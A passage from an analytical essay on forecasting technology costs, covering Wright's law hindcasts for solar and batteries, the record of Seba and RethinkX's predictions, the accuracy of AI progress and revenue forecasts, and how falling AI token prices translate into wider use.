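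Many of the models used Wright's law, but their builders added limits on how fast solar power could spread and set minimum costs for it, partly to stop the models from switching to solar implausibly quickly. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums, and Way and colleagues found no empirical evidence for such limits. A stated minimum price for AI deserves similar suspicion unless someone can derive it from a measured constraint.

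Way and colleagues' method adds random shocks to Wright's law, so each forecast is a range of costs with probabilities. In hindcasts for solar power, wind power and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen, were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, though the ranges were wide enough to allow for this. In length and volatility, the AI price record resembles the electrolyser record more than the solar one. Like earlier tests of Wright's law, the hindcasts used actual later deployment, an advantage that real forecasts lack.

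Farmer and Lafond's 2013 solar forecast is a test without that advantage. Their figures imply a central price of about 25 cents per watt for 2025, in 2013 dollars, and a range of 11 to 56 cents within one typical error. The export price in 2025 was about 10 US cents, or roughly 7 cents in 2013 dollars. That is between one and two typical errors below the central forecast, a miss the method allowed for. Manufacturers were selling at a loss, so their costs were somewhat closer to the forecast.

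Forecasters do not always underestimate technology. The official projections did better for mature technologies such as fossil fuels. Way and colleagues note that most technologies have shown no long-run fall in inflation-adjusted cost. The cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide, for example, has not declined in fifty years of commercial use.

### Seba's record

In the subtitle of his 2014 book, *Clean Disruption of Energy and Transportation*, Seba predicted that Silicon Valley would make oil, nuclear power, natural gas, coal, electric utilities and conventional cars obsolete by 2030. In its ten-year review, RethinkX lists only the predictions it considers correct, so the review can't show how often he was wrong.

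Seba's cost forecasts have held up well. RethinkX says that capital costs have fallen by more than 66% for solar power and 78% for batteries since publication. Independent data support the solar claim, with module prices falling from 82 cents per watt in 2013 to about 10 cents in 2025. The battery decline equals about 14% a year over ten years, which matches the older of his two battery rates. The faster rate of 20% a year, which he reported for 2010 to 2016, would have produced a fall of 89%.

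Forecasts of adoption have done less well. RethinkX credits Seba with predicting the growth of solar capacity from 2013 to 2023 almost exactly, but he made the prediction for the world and RethinkX compares it with China. China's capacity grew by about 42% a year, while world capacity grew by 26% a year, or about tenfold over the decade. At China's rate, world capacity would have grown more than thirtyfold. World coal consumption also reached a record in 2024, so coal is not close to obsolete.

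Electric cars have spread quickly but unevenly. RethinkX points to at least eleven countries where they make up more than 30% of new car sales. Worldwide, electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up just over a fifth of new car sales in 2024 and a much smaller share of the cars on the road. Sales would have to rise extremely fast to make conventional cars obsolete by 2030.

The largest gap between forecast and outcome concerns self-driving cars. In 2017 RethinkX forecast that fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95% of US passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval, which it expected around 2021. In a later review, it counted more than 200,000 driverless rides a week as a success. Even a million rides a week, averaging ten miles each, would be about half a billion miles a year, or less than 0.02% of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive.

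RethinkX now has a more cautious timetable and expects the energy and transport disruptions to reach 80% of their final size before roughly 2040. Seba was right that these technologies would get much cheaper, and on solar power he was well ahead of many official models. But he expected the old industries to disappear too soon.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

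Some of Todd's own forecasts were far too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

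Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high.

He gives two reasons for his low benchmark forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

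Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers to a survey with the results at the end of 2025. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and AI scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60%, and it scored 72.6%. The largest error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

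These records concern capability and revenue, so they don't directly show that forecasts of AI prices are too cautious. Projecting a faster fall in prices because past forecasters underestimated progress could also count the same progress twice, since a price trend fitted to data from 2024 to 2026 already includes the rapid progress that surprised them.

### From a cheaper task to wider use

Cost often matters most when it passes a threshold, such as the price of paying a person for the same work. If a task starts at price P₀ and becomes competitive at P₁, and its price falls by a factor of d each year, the wait is

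ln(P₀/P₁) / ln d.

Suppose a person would charge $2,000 for Epoch AI's $50,000 task. The AI price reaches that level after 1.4 years if it falls tenfold a year, 2.9 years if it falls threefold and 6.1 years if it falls 1.7-fold. An error in the starting price shifts the predicted date less when prices fall faster. If the price falls tenfold a year, a starting price ten times too low makes the date one year too early. On solar's curve of about 11% a year, the same error makes it about 20 years too early.

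A price curve can't show when an AI task will become affordable until some model can do the task. That date depends on capability, and price curves for tasks that AI can already do can't predict it. Self-driving cars are an example. Lidar became dramatically cheaper, but a cheap sensor doesn't make a car able to drive safely in every city or give the operator permission to run it there.

Once a task becomes possible and cheap, use can respond unpredictably to price. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that a measure of price elasticity on OpenRouter dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. If prices fell another tenfold, use would grow more than 300,000-fold at an elasticity of 5.5, but about 16-fold at 1.2. The higher figure probably reflects new models and the spread of agents as well as lower prices, so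 it is a poor basis for predicting demand.

Phillips connects the recent slowdown in spending to the Jevons paradox, where using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Token use has risen as prices have fallen, but AI companies need customers to spend more money. Ramp's lead economist told Phillips that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending fastest, partly because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work.

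Lower token prices also don't remove the need to fix or redo an AI's work. The data company Entelligence.AI, whose figures 许 cites, found that only 18 cents of each dollar spent on tokens at 2,444 companies produced something of value to users. Most of the rest went on fixing bugs that AI had introduced and redoing work. If the useful share rose to 90%, the cost of each unit of useful output would fall by 80%, even if token prices stayed the same.

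Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider economy have been much more accurate than forecasts of benchmark scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Most also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.
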